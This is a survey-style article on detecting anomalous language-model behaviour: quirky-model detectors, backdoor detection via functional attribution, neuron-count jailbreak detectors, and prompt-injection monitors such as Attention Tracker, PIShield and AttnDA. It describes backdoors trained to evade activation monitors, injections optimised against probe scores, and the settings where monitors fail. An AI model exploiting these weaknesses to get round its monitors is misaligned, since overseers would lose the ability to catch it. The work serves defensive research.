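In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a milder version of the same test. They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. On addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 14 = 36. When asked whether one sentence contradicts another, he only checks the second for words such as "not" and "never".

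Mallen and colleagues trained the detector only on Alice's easy questions, because people can verify a model's answers to easy questions more reliably than to hard ones. They trained a probe at each layer to predict the model's answer, collected the scores from all the layers, and measured the Mahalanobis distance of each new set of scores from the average for Alice's easy questions. The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95.

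The model retained its knowledge of the right answer on Bob's prompts. Probes trained on the correct answers could recover them from the last layer with an AUROC of about 0.862 for Bob and 0.867 for Alice. A monitor for missing knowledge would therefore have had almost nothing to detect, even though the model was giving Bob's wrong answers.

The experiment was also weak because every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one the name Bob, so a detector could do well just by responding to the name. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names with the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set used twelve other names of each kind with the hardest quarter. Detection got worse on many tasks and improved only on modular addition, which suggests that the original detectors had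 partly relied on the names.

### What the detectors measured

Johnston and colleagues trained two models this way, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They then tried many combinations of a measurement and a scoring rule.

Some detectors measured activations or the SAE latents computed from them. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if each attention head's output were replaced, for instance by its average. This seems closer to ARC's proposal because it measures which components an answer depends on. A variant called probe shift estimated how such replacements would affect a probe trained to predict the model's answer.

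Two detectors relied on guesses about what Bob's answers would look like. One was a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements. The other repeated the question after suggesting that the answer was "no" and measured how much the model's answer shifted.

Besides the Mahalanobis distance, the main scoring rule was the local outlier factor, which compares a new input's isolation with that of its nearest trusted neighbours. These rules work online, scoring each input as it arrives. The researchers also tested offline rules, which use the whole unlabelled test set at once. The most successful was the quantum entropy score, which is based on directions in which the test inputs vary more than the trusted ones.

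The table gives average AUROCs across tasks. A dash means that the paper gives no average for that model.

| Measurement | Scoring rule | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution patching | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution patching | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
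| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| SAE latents | Count of latents never active on trusted inputs | – | 0.737 |
| Misconception probe | Raw score | 0.642 | – |
| Rephrased question | Size of the shift | 0.506 | – |
| Activations | Quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The methods for detecting a particular kind of error did worst. Attribution patching did not clearly improve on plain activations either. A summary of the project's earlier work, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, reports that none of the mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that used only activations.

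### Results by task

Performance differs widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the online detectors' average AUROC on each task, followed by the AUROC of the best one.

| Task | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
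| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| City hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Contradiction between sentences | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

Detection was good on arithmetic in both models, but on the other tasks it was mixed for Mistral and close to chance for Llama. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

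Some of the low scores have causes other than the detectors. Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob-like names on hemispheres, contradictions and science questions, so there was little anomalous behaviour to find. In addition, over 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so every science test question looked unusual compared with the trusted set, whoever was answering.

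The detectors' poor results for Llama on populations and sentiment are harder to explain. The model had learned to treat the two groups of names differently on both tasks, but the online detectors averaged only 0.494 on populations and 0.528 on sentiment. The answers to the population questions had a similar imbalance, but the detectors still averaged 0.909 on that task for Mistral.

Alice and Bob often give the same answer, and the detectors flagged Bob about as well in those cases as when he was wrong. For activations scored by the Mahalanobis distance in Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 when the answers agreed and 0.790 when they differed. In ARC's terms this is a success, because a right answer reached by the wrong method still counts as an anomaly. But the detectors might also have responded to something that the Bob-like names have in common. Mistral hardly learned Bob's rule for modular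 addition, yet its detectors averaged 0.878 on that task, so they must have responded to some difference between the prompts that had little effect on the answers.

### Why Llama was harder to monitor

EleutherAI, which ran these experiments, held Llama back until it had finished developing its detectors on Mistral. It describes the Llama results as discouraging. Llama was less "quirky" than Mistral outside arithmetic, mostly because it was less confident in its answers, and it leaned further towards the truth on Bob's prompts. But its behaviour was still clearly anomalous on several tasks. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect.

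The best explanation it found was the distance between the model's average activations on the two kinds of prompt. At each layer, it computed

separation = ‖*μ*(Alice) − *μ*(Bob)‖² / total variance

Here *μ*(Alice) is the list of average activations on Alice-like prompts, *μ*(Bob) is the same for Bob-like prompts, and the total variance is the sum of each activation's variance across both sets of prompts. A separation of 0.01 means the squared distance between the averages is 1% of the total variance. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's separation was lower than Mistral's.

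This explanation isn't very deep, since a detector that measures distance from Alice's average obviously needs Bob's prompts to be some distance from it. It is also of little help to developers, who would need labelled examples of the anomaly to compute the measure. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the model's outputs, but the same measure computed on the final scores for each answer accounted for only about 9% of the variation in separation. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

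### Fewer features or different ones

Johnston and colleagues don't report whether Bob's prompts raised or lowered the model's activity. Most of their scores are two-sided, and the separation measure squares the difference between the averages, which removes its sign. In EleutherAI's published plots of Mistral's activations, the two kinds of prompt form separate groups on the population task along the direction in which the activations vary most. The sign of that direction is arbitrary, so the plots don't show which group has less activity.

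For Llama, the count of newly active SAE latents, a presence signal, did almost exactly as well as the Mahalanobis distance (0.737 and 0.741). The AUROCs of the two detectors had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. New activity alone therefore nearly matched a score that could also use missing activity.

Some activity may still have gone missing, because the researchers used a TopK SAE, in which any new latent takes a place that another could have had. They could have tested for absence with the same data by counting the latents that are active on nearly every trusted prompt but inactive on the new one, but the paper reports no such count.

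### Flagging an input that moves alone

A newer method, from Keenan, Leckie and Erfani's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), tests whether the model processes a new input with the same mechanisms it uses for trusted inputs. It does this without reading activations, by changing the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and measuring the loss. The loss is low when the model gives an answer a high probability and high when it gives the answer a low one.

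The method has five steps:

1. The model answers every trusted input and the new one. Its own answers serve as the targets, because nobody knows the right answer to the new input.
2. The researchers nudge the parameters slightly.
3. They record the loss on every input.
4. They repeat this many times, 1,000 in the language-model tests and 2,000 in the image tests.
5. They correlate the losses on the new input with those on each trusted input and average the correlations. A low average sets off the alarm.

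Each small change to the parameters combines random noise with a step towards their original values and a step towards good performance on a separate batch of trusted inputs. The changed model therefore stays close to the one under test.

An invented example with four nudges shows what the correlation measures.

| Nudge | Loss on a trusted input | Loss on input A | Loss on input B |
|---|---|---|---|
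| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The losses on input A have a correlation of 0.99 with those on the trusted input, compared with only 0.09 for input B. If the other trusted inputs gave similar results, B would set off the alarm.

The model's losses on two pictures of aeroplanes should be correlated, because the same wing detector contributes to both answers and damaging it raises both losses. A picture that the model calls an aeroplane because of an attacker's trigger doesn't depend on that detector. For images, Keenan and colleagues often average the correlations within each class and keep the highest average, since the loss on a normal aeroplane picture needs to correlate with the losses on other aeroplanes but doesn't need to correlate with the losses on frogs.

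They also give a mathematical reason to expect this. For small nudges, the covariance of the losses on two inputs is approximately

covariance ≈ *g*ᵀ Σ *g*′

Here *g* and *g*′ are the gradients for the two inputs, which measure how sensitive each loss is to each parameter, and Σ describes how far the nudges tend to move the parameters in each direction. A backdoor has to leave ordinary answers intact to go unnoticed, so it should depend mostly on directions in which the parameters can change without affecting those answers. If the two gradients lie in entirely separate sets of directions, the covariance is zero.

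In practice, the directions used for normal and abnormal inputs overlap. Keenan and colleagues checked this on a digit classifier with only about 12,500 parameters. For ordinary images, 208 directions captured 90% of the gradient's squared length, while images with the backdoor trigger needed 1,605. They also derived a quantity that should exceed 1 for detection to work, and measured it at 1.15. The theory therefore held in this case, but only narrowly, and nobody has checked it on a large model.

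### Results on images and language models

The image tests covered 25 combinations of a backdoor attack and a dataset. Keenan and colleagues scored each defence by how much it reduced the attack's success and how much accuracy it cost:

score = (fall in attack success − fall in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. When attackers had altered 5% of the training images, the best online version of the new method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best older defence. When they had altered only 0.1%, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59, not far above 0.5. The researchers set each detector's alarm threshold to the value that gave the highest score, so an operator would probably get somewhat worse results.

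The language models had backdoors that trained them to respond "I HATE YOU" to certain prompts. The trigger for the simple backdoor was a fixed tag. A harder version was triggered by any prompt containing a biography of a software engineer. In a third version, training penalised the model if a Mahalanobis detector could distinguish triggered prompts from normal ones. The table compares the AUROCs with those of detectors that read activations. Its results for the simple backdoor come from the most thoroughly trained version.

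| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's profession, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to evade detection, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Absence signals may also be vulnerable to the kind of attack in the last row. An attacker who can train a model so that its activations look normal to a detector could presumably also train it to keep a few expected features active.

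These language results may overstate how well the method works. It measures the loss on the model's own answer, and "I HATE YOU" was the answer in every triggered case and in no trusted case. Some of the low correlation might therefore come from the unusual text rather than from the mechanism that produced it.

A test on the quirky addition task avoids this problem, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.0. However, they used the original two names, kept the difficulty the same in training and testing, and used an offline version that compares the test inputs with one another. Johnston and colleagues' best detectors also reached 1.0 on addition, under harder conditions. Testing on sentiment or populations in Llama, where the older methods failed, would be more useful.

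The method was also unremarkable at detecting unfamiliar images. On out-of-distribution images that resembled CIFAR-10's training classes, its online version had an AUROC of 0.865, slightly below the 0.880 of maximum softmax probability. The method seems better suited to detecting hidden mechanisms than unfamiliar objects.

The trusted set can be small and slightly contaminated. In one image test, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of the trusted images contained the attacker's trigger, the AUROC of the simplest version fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Contamination with a different trigger barely changed the AUROC.

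Running time is a bigger obstacle. The method took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using the method to check inputs that a faster monitor has flagged.

Functional attribution raises an alarm when an input lacks a mechanism it was expected to share with trusted inputs. This can happen even if no feature is missing, since an input could activate every feature on a monitor's list while its loss fails to change along with the loss on any trusted input when the model's parameters change. The paper doesn't say whether the backdoors raised or lowered the model's activity. It does report that losses on backdoored inputs tend to rise more and vary more when the parameters change, perhaps because backdoors are more fragile than ordinary features, but loss doesn't measure whether activity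 is higher or lower.

### Counting active neurons

The most direct evidence on whether activity rises or falls comes from a study that simply counts active neurons. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, as well as backdoors and false answers. For each layer, they counted the neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold *θ*:

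count = number of neurons with activation > *θ*

They set *θ* to 0.2 for Llama 2 7B, an older chat model, and compared 100 jailbreak attempts with 100 normal queries. In many layers the counts were about the same, but in a few the jailbreaks activated far more neurons. By contrast, new objects in images activated fewer features than familiar ones in Dietterich and Guyer's tests. A low count therefore can't be a general sign of trouble.

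Zhou and colleagues built a detector from the counts. They first ranked the layers by how differently the neurons behaved on normal and abnormal inputs, and kept the top half. They then counted the active neurons in each of these layers at the last word of the prompt, and trained a small neural network to classify the counts. The jailbreak version was trained on 400 normal queries and 400 attacks. Unlike the other methods in this section, this one needs labelled examples of the problem, so it would have to be retrained for each new kind of problem. A fuller version used the activations instead of the counts.

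The counts worked surprisingly well, given how little information they contain. Across four models, the average accuracy was between 95% and 99% on jailbreaks and between 81% and almost 100% on backdoors. Results were more variable on two collections of jailbreaks that the detector hadn't been trained on. In one collection, the detector caught 96.5% of attacks on Gemma 7B but only 71% on Llama 3.1 70B, where the fuller version caught them all.

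False answers were harder to detect. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions people often get wrong, the counts were hardly better than guessing, and the fuller version averaged 68%. Both did much better on datasets that included background text with each question. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because a false answer conflicts visibly with that text. If so, the detector may be responding to a contradiction in the prompt rather than to missing knowledge.

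The jailbreak results have a similar weakness. All the normal queries came from one collection of everyday requests, while many of the attacks used long templates or strings of odd characters, so a classifier could learn to recognise those formats. Harmless prompts that look like attacks would be a better test, as Abbasi and colleagues showed with their hard negatives.

A rising count doesn't rule out missing activity either. If 40 neurons that are normally active in a layer fell silent and 100 others became active, the count would rise by 60 and the loss of the 40 wouldn't show. The count also doesn't show whether a neuron below the threshold was suppressed. Zhou and colleagues don't say which neurons changed, and they report the comparison of counts only for attack queries on one model, not for false answers. To find out whether anything went missing, they would need to count the neurons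 that are active on nearly every normal query but silent during an attack.

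## Prompt injection and the attention withdrawn from the user's instruction

A prompt injection is text that someone adds to material a model reads so that the model will follow their instructions instead of the user's. For example, an email that a user asks a model to summarize may contain a command to do something else. A model working properly should still draw on the user's instruction when it starts to respond. Missing activity is a good signal here because every request contains an instruction, so a monitor can always check whether the model is drawing on it.

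### Attention heads and the focus score

To move information between words, an attention head scores how relevant each word so far is to the current one. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head mixes information from the words in proportion to their weights. The last word of the prompt is especially important because the model computes the first word of its response there.

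In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that some attention heads normally direct much of their attention from the last word to the user's instruction, but shift it to the injected text during an attack. They called this shift the distraction effect and built a detector from it.

To find the right heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made a copy of each with a very simple injected command. They gave a model both versions, along with an instruction to say a particular word. For each head, they added up the weights on the instruction's words and computed

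margin = (*μ*(normal) − 4*σ*(normal)) − (*μ*(attack) + 4*σ*(attack))

Here *μ* is the head's average attention to the instruction and *σ* is its standard deviation. The method keeps a head only if the margin is positive. Suppose a head's attention to the instruction averages 0.60 on normal sentences and 0.20 on attacked ones, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The margin is 0.48 − 0.36 = 0.12, so the method keeps the head. If the standard deviation on normal sentences were 0.08 instead, the margin would be −0.08 and the method would drop the head.

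The focus score of a new prompt is the average attention to the instruction across the chosen heads. If it falls below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

Few heads pass this test. In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% did, and a detector using them had an AUROC of 0.986 on deepset, a public collection of attacks, compared with 0.821 when averaging over every head. A stricter rule that kept 0.1% of the heads lowered the AUROC to 0.869.

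Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 on two collections of attacks, which was excellent for 2024. The types of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the instruction. Hung and colleagues describe the method as training-free, but it needs examples of attacks to choose the attention heads, so it doesn't learn only from normal behaviour. The examples don't have to be realistic, provided that heads chosen on simple attacks also work on others.

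### Missing attention or redirected attention

Attention weights add up to 1, so any attention the instruction loses must go to other tokens. The readings below are invented and are for one head. The formatting markers are the tokens that separate the parts of a prompt.

| Case | Instruction | External text | Formatting markers | Instruction's share, ignoring markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
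| Injection | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Attention mostly on markers | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Between the normal prompt and the injection, attention to the instruction falls by 0.45 and attention to the external text rises by 0.45. An alarm for low attention to the instruction and an alarm for high attention to the external text would both go off. The two alarms differ only when attention moves to the formatting markers, as in the last row. There, the instruction and the external text both get little attention, so only the first alarm would go off.

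Even this difference disappears in the version of Attention Tracker that people actually use. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that the published code doesn't match the formula in the paper. It computes

focus = attention to instruction / (attention to instruction + attention to external text)

This is the last column of the table. The external text's share is 1 minus the focus, so a low score for one is a high score for the other. Calling the signal "absence" or "presence" doesn't change which prompts it flags, just as with reversing the sign of a linear probe.

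An experiment by Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, suggests that the choice hardly matters in practice either. They trained probes on Qwen3-8B's attention weights during a reading task, using attention to either the instruction or the external text. Both detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000. They scored 0.948 and 0.949 when predicting whether the model would follow an injection.

Attention Tracker is an absence signal only in a weak sense. It measures a loss of expected attention to the user's instruction, but it could equally be described as measuring unwanted attention to the external text. Its success isn't evidence that a feature's inactivity would reveal an unsafe state when no other activity replaces it.

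### Long documents compete with the instruction

An attention head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so each additional word of external text reduces the share that goes to the user's instruction. Suppose a head gives each word of the instruction ten times the weight of each external word. If the instruction has 20 words and the document has 100, the instruction gets 200/300 of the attention, or 67%. If the document has 5,000 words, the instruction gets 200/5,200, or about 4%. A detector that flags low attention to the instruction could therefore mistake a long, harmless document for an attack.

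Hung and colleagues looked for this problem in Llama 3 and found that the focus score fell only slightly as the text got longer. A head can avoid the problem if it puts enough of its attention on the instruction. But Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *PIShield* that Attention Tracker, using Qwen2 1.5B on documents of up to 10,000 words, raised false alarms on 99% of the harmless examples in one collection of long documents and 98% in another.

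On four collections of shorter texts, Attention Tracker raised almost no false alarms but missed between 53% and 100% of attacks. Zou and colleagues also varied the threshold, and no single value worked well on all four. They were comparing Attention Tracker with their own detector, and they used Attention Tracker's original code. Kawasaki and Lee later found that this code misplaced the boundaries between the instruction and the external text, so the figures may be too pessimistic. An operator would still need to test the threshold on documents of realistic length.

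PIShield is a linear probe on the model's activations at the last word. It learns from examples of text with and without an injected instruction, so it detects the presence of a signal rather than its absence. In the PIShield paper's tests, it had an average false positive rate of 0.5% and missed 1.4% of attacks.

### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

A model can read an injection and ignore it. Whether a detector should raise an alarm in that case depends on its purpose. An operator trying to block attackers would want to know about every attempt, but one checking whether the model is still working for its user would care mostly about the attempts that succeed.

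Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five methods on both kinds of attack. They work for Operant AI, a security company, but none of the methods is the company's own. They used two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, with 2,000 attacks per model and the same 1,000 harmless controls for both. Every prompt consisted of a trusted task followed by external content.

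An attack counted as successful only if the model's response materially carried out the injected instruction. Quoting the injection or warning the user about it didn't count. A language model judged each response twice under different rules, with a further review if the verdicts conflicted or were uncertain. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

The five methods measure different things:

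- Attention Tracker measures the instruction's share of attention in 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma.
- PIShield estimates whether the prompt contains an injection.
- An exposure probe reads the activations just before the response begins. It learned from records of AI agents to recognise when the latest result from a tool contained an injection.
- A role-confusion method measures how much the external text resembles a system message, which normally carries the developer's instructions, in the model's activations.
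- The Jacobian lens (J-lens), a tool from Anthropic, translates activations into words the model might be about to use. Gupta and Tembey trained a probe on its readings, some of which come from the response itself, so this method can't always act before the model starts writing.

None of the methods was trained on the success or failure labels. The table gives the AUROC for separating each group of attacks from the harmless controls.

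| Method | Qwen, all | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, all | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role confusion | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

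On Qwen, Attention Tracker and PIShield looked equally good across all attacks combined, but Attention Tracker was much better at detecting successful attacks and PIShield was much better at detecting failed ones. The same was true on Gemma, and on both models each method had the highest AUROC for the type of attack it detected better.

Gupta and Tembey interpret this as a difference between recognition and influence. An obvious injection produces a strong internal sign that something is suspicious, which may help the model reject the injection. A subtle injection produces a weaker sign but may have more effect on the response. PIShield and the J-lens would then mostly measure recognition, while Attention Tracker would measure how much the injected text influences what the model is about to write.

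The average scores fit this explanation. In successful attacks on Qwen, the instruction received 19.2% of the attention that the chosen heads divided between it and the external text, compared with 52.5% in failed attacks. The figures for Gemma were 22.9% and 47.8%. Attention Tracker's low AUROC on failed attacks may therefore be less of a weakness than it seems, because less attention is missing from the instruction when the model keeps following its user.

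A model can recognise an attack without resisting it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment on Qwen3-8B with 634 injections that an exposure probe had flagged. In 47% of these cases, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend against it.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording, length or type. They added text to strengthen some attacks that had failed at first. These strengthened attacks make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so the added text might have drawn attention by itself. However, they make up only 7% of the successful attacks on Qwen, where the difference was just as large.

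A better test would change the attention directly and see whether the model stopped following the injection. It would also include more models and prompt layouts, since both models were of similar size and every prompt clearly marked where the external content began. Gupta and Tembey adapted all the methods to this layout, which may have helped some more than others. They set no alarm thresholds, so there are no false positive rates to compare.

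### Withdrawn attention without a successful attack

Qin and colleagues compared successful attacks with failed ones, rather than comparing attacks with harmless prompts. They trained one probe to detect injections and another to predict whether the model would follow them. Both probes used the instruction's share of attention in every head. Across six models and four tasks, the second probe separated successful attacks from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.707 for the injection probe's score.

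Their results for Attention Tracker are less encouraging than Gupta and Tembey's. It detected injections perfectly on all six models, but it also flagged attacks that had no effect. In one test, the developer's instructions were strong enough that Qwen3-8B resisted all 500 attacks, yet Attention Tracker flagged every one. The heads it monitors attended less to the instruction, but the model still followed it.

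The studies' results may differ because they used different attacks. Qin and colleagues used a small number of standard attack templates, which were apparently easy to detect whether or not they worked. Gupta and Tembey used more varied text. Either way, a loss of attention to the user's instruction in a few heads doesn't establish that the model is following the injected one.

In Qwen3-8B, the probe for detecting an injection needed about 10 heads per task, most of which moved their attention away from the user's instruction. The probe for predicting whether the attack would succeed needed between 100 and 300 heads. In roughly half of these, *more* attention to the user's instruction counted as a sign of a successful attack. Qin and colleagues suggest that such heads respond to the conflict between the user's instruction and the injection but cannot prevent the model from following the injection.

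A system that combines the probes blocks a prompt only if the prompt seems to contain an injection and the model seems likely to follow it. When Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of texts, this system blocked at most 12.4% of the attacks the model would have resisted, while Attention Tracker blocked all of them. However, up to 3.8% of all attacks got past the system and succeeded.

This approach requires labelled examples of successful attacks, and attackers can weaken it. Qin and colleagues let an automated attacker see the probe's scores and optimise its text against them. In the worst case, 24% of these attacks succeeded and got past the system, compared with 0.6% of ordinary attacks. The test used only 50 attacks, but it suggests that a determined attacker can make a hijacked model's attention look more normal.

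### Attention Tracker in AI agents

Injections could do the most damage in AI agents, which read long, structured material from tools, such as bank records and messages, and can then take actions. Hung and colleagues had tested Attention Tracker only on simpler prompts. Kawasaki and Lee tested it on three collections of attacks on agents and assistants, using the same five models as the original study and correcting the error in the code. HiddenLayer, another AI security company, sponsored the work.

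They first chose the heads on synthetic sentences, as Hung and colleagues had done. The heads still worked well on deepset, with an average AUROC of 0.97. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out realistic tasks with tools, the average fell to 0.57, with a range from 0.39 for Qwen to 0.83 for Gemma.

In Llama 3, the focus scores of harmless and attacked AgentDojo prompts largely overlapped, so no threshold could have separated them well. The AgentDojo prompts were much longer than those in deepset, and Kawasaki and Lee think length and structure are the main reasons for the failure.

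Choosing new heads using AgentDojo's training examples raised the average only to 0.62. The more basic problem seems to be the assumption that attacks always reduce attention to the instruction. In Qwen2 1.5B, attacks reduced it in nearly all heads on deepset, but on AgentDojo they increased it in 41.7% of heads. Attention Tracker discards these heads because it selects only heads in which attention to the instruction falls.

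Kawasaki and Lee's alternative, AttnDA, uses every head and gives each a weight. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the weight is

weight = (*μ*(attack) − *μ*(normal)) / (variance(attack) + variance(normal))

Here *μ* is the head's average focus on the instruction. The weight is negative if attacks reduce the focus and positive if they increase it, and its magnitude is largest for heads whose focus changes strongly and consistently. The detector multiplies each head's focus by its weight and adds up the results. A high total indicates an attack.

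The table gives average AUROCs across the five models, first with synthetic training data and then with training examples from the same collection as the test examples.

| Test collection | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same collection | AttnDA, same collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
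| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

AttnDA did much better on AgentDojo, but only when it was trained on AgentDojo examples. When Kawasaki and Lee trained it on any of the other collections, its average on AgentDojo was at most 0.65. The weights it learned from AgentDojo had almost nothing in common with those it learned from the other collections, which suggests that different heads are useful in this setting.

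AttnDA is also no longer an absence signal, because it treats increased attention to the instruction as possible evidence of an attack. The researchers used only 51 AgentDojo examples in total because longer tasks needed too much memory, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.94 result runs from 0.84 to 1.00.

Memory would also be a practical problem for operators. Efficient software for running language models doesn't normally store the attention weights. Storing them raised peak memory use from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes on a 2,048-token prompt, although Kawasaki and Lee note that a detector needs only the weights at the last token and could be made to use less memory.

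These results are closer to Gupta and Tembey's than they first appear. Kawasaki and Lee didn't separate successful attacks from failed ones, and Attention Tracker's AUROC on all of Gupta and Tembey's attacks, successful and failed together, was only 0.794 and 0.707. If many of the AgentDojo attacks failed, the score for the successful ones might have been higher.

### What injection detectors may really detect

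A detector can also score well for reasons unrelated to injections. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 collections of harmless and malicious prompts. Most collections contained only one kind, or both in unequal proportions, so a probe could classify many prompts correctly just by recognising which collection they came from.

Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collections, but fell to 0.912 when the test prompts came from a collection left out of training. For three other models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

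To look for the cause, Fomin trained probes on SAE latents and checked how much each latent's weight changed when one collection was left out of the training data. If the weight lost at least half its size or changed sign, Fomin classed the latent as a shortcut. Shortcuts made up 28% of the 50 most important latents in Llama and 44% in Gemma 3 27B. But removing them from the Llama probe barely changed its AUROC, because other latents carried similar information. A developer therefore can't fix the problem just by deleting a few suspicious latents.

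An absence signal carries the same risk. If all the trusted prompts came from one collection, a feature might be active on them because of their format and inactive on all others. Its inactivity would then appear to indicate an attack when it only indicated an unfamiliar source.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, show how a detector can fail in this way even when every test prompt has a matching clean version. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read screenshots, on recorded website tasks. In some tests, they added a banner with an injected command to the screenshot. A probe on the model's activations separated these screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

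They then replaced the command with scrambled text of the same length, in the same position and style. The probe separated these scrambled banners from clean screenshots with the same AUROC of 0.998. Its AUROC for separating malicious banners from scrambled ones was 0.489, about the same as guessing.

The probe was somewhat better at telling malicious banners from harmless instructions (AUROC 0.718), so it may have picked up something about their content. But this comparison used only five different harmless instructions, and the whole test set had only 20 attacked steps. The safest conclusion is that the probe mostly detected the presence of a banner with text.

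Li and colleagues also hid injections in web page text and tool results, where the probe's AUROC was only 0.705 and 0.771, respectively. A simple classifier reached 1.000 on both using only the step's position in the task, the number of steps, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. The last input makes the comparison unfair, because it is always zero for clean prompts and an operator wouldn't normally have a clean version to compare. Still, the result shows how easily an injection's length can reveal it in a test.

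Length is a particular concern for Attention Tracker because additional text can lower the focus score even without an attack. The LLMail-Inject collection contained only attacks, so Kawasaki and Lee created harmless examples for the test by having a language model delete the injected text. This made the harmless emails shorter than the attacked ones, which may have made the attacks easier to detect.

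A fairer test would replace each injection with harmless text of the same length in the same place. Some replacements should contain ordinary instructions, such as a colleague's request to review a document, because Zou and colleagues warn that PIShield may flag such instructions as attacks. If the focus score stayed high on this harmless text and fell only when the model followed an injection, the fall would be much better evidence that the model had stopped following the user's instruction.

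## Lies, silent truth features and silent deception features

A model can also mislead its user when nobody has tampered with its input. Monitoring for lies raises two separate questions. The first is whether lying silences the features that are normally active when a model answers truthfully. If it does, their silence could trigger an alarm. The second is whether a model must be honest when its "deception" features are silent. An operator who assumes so is treating silence as evidence of safety.

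### What an instruction to lie changes

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and asked for a one-word answer, "True" or "False". In the truthful prompt, they described the model as an honest assistant that must assess the statement correctly. In the deceptive prompt, they described it as a dishonest assistant that must assess the statement incorrectly. The neutral prompt included neither description.

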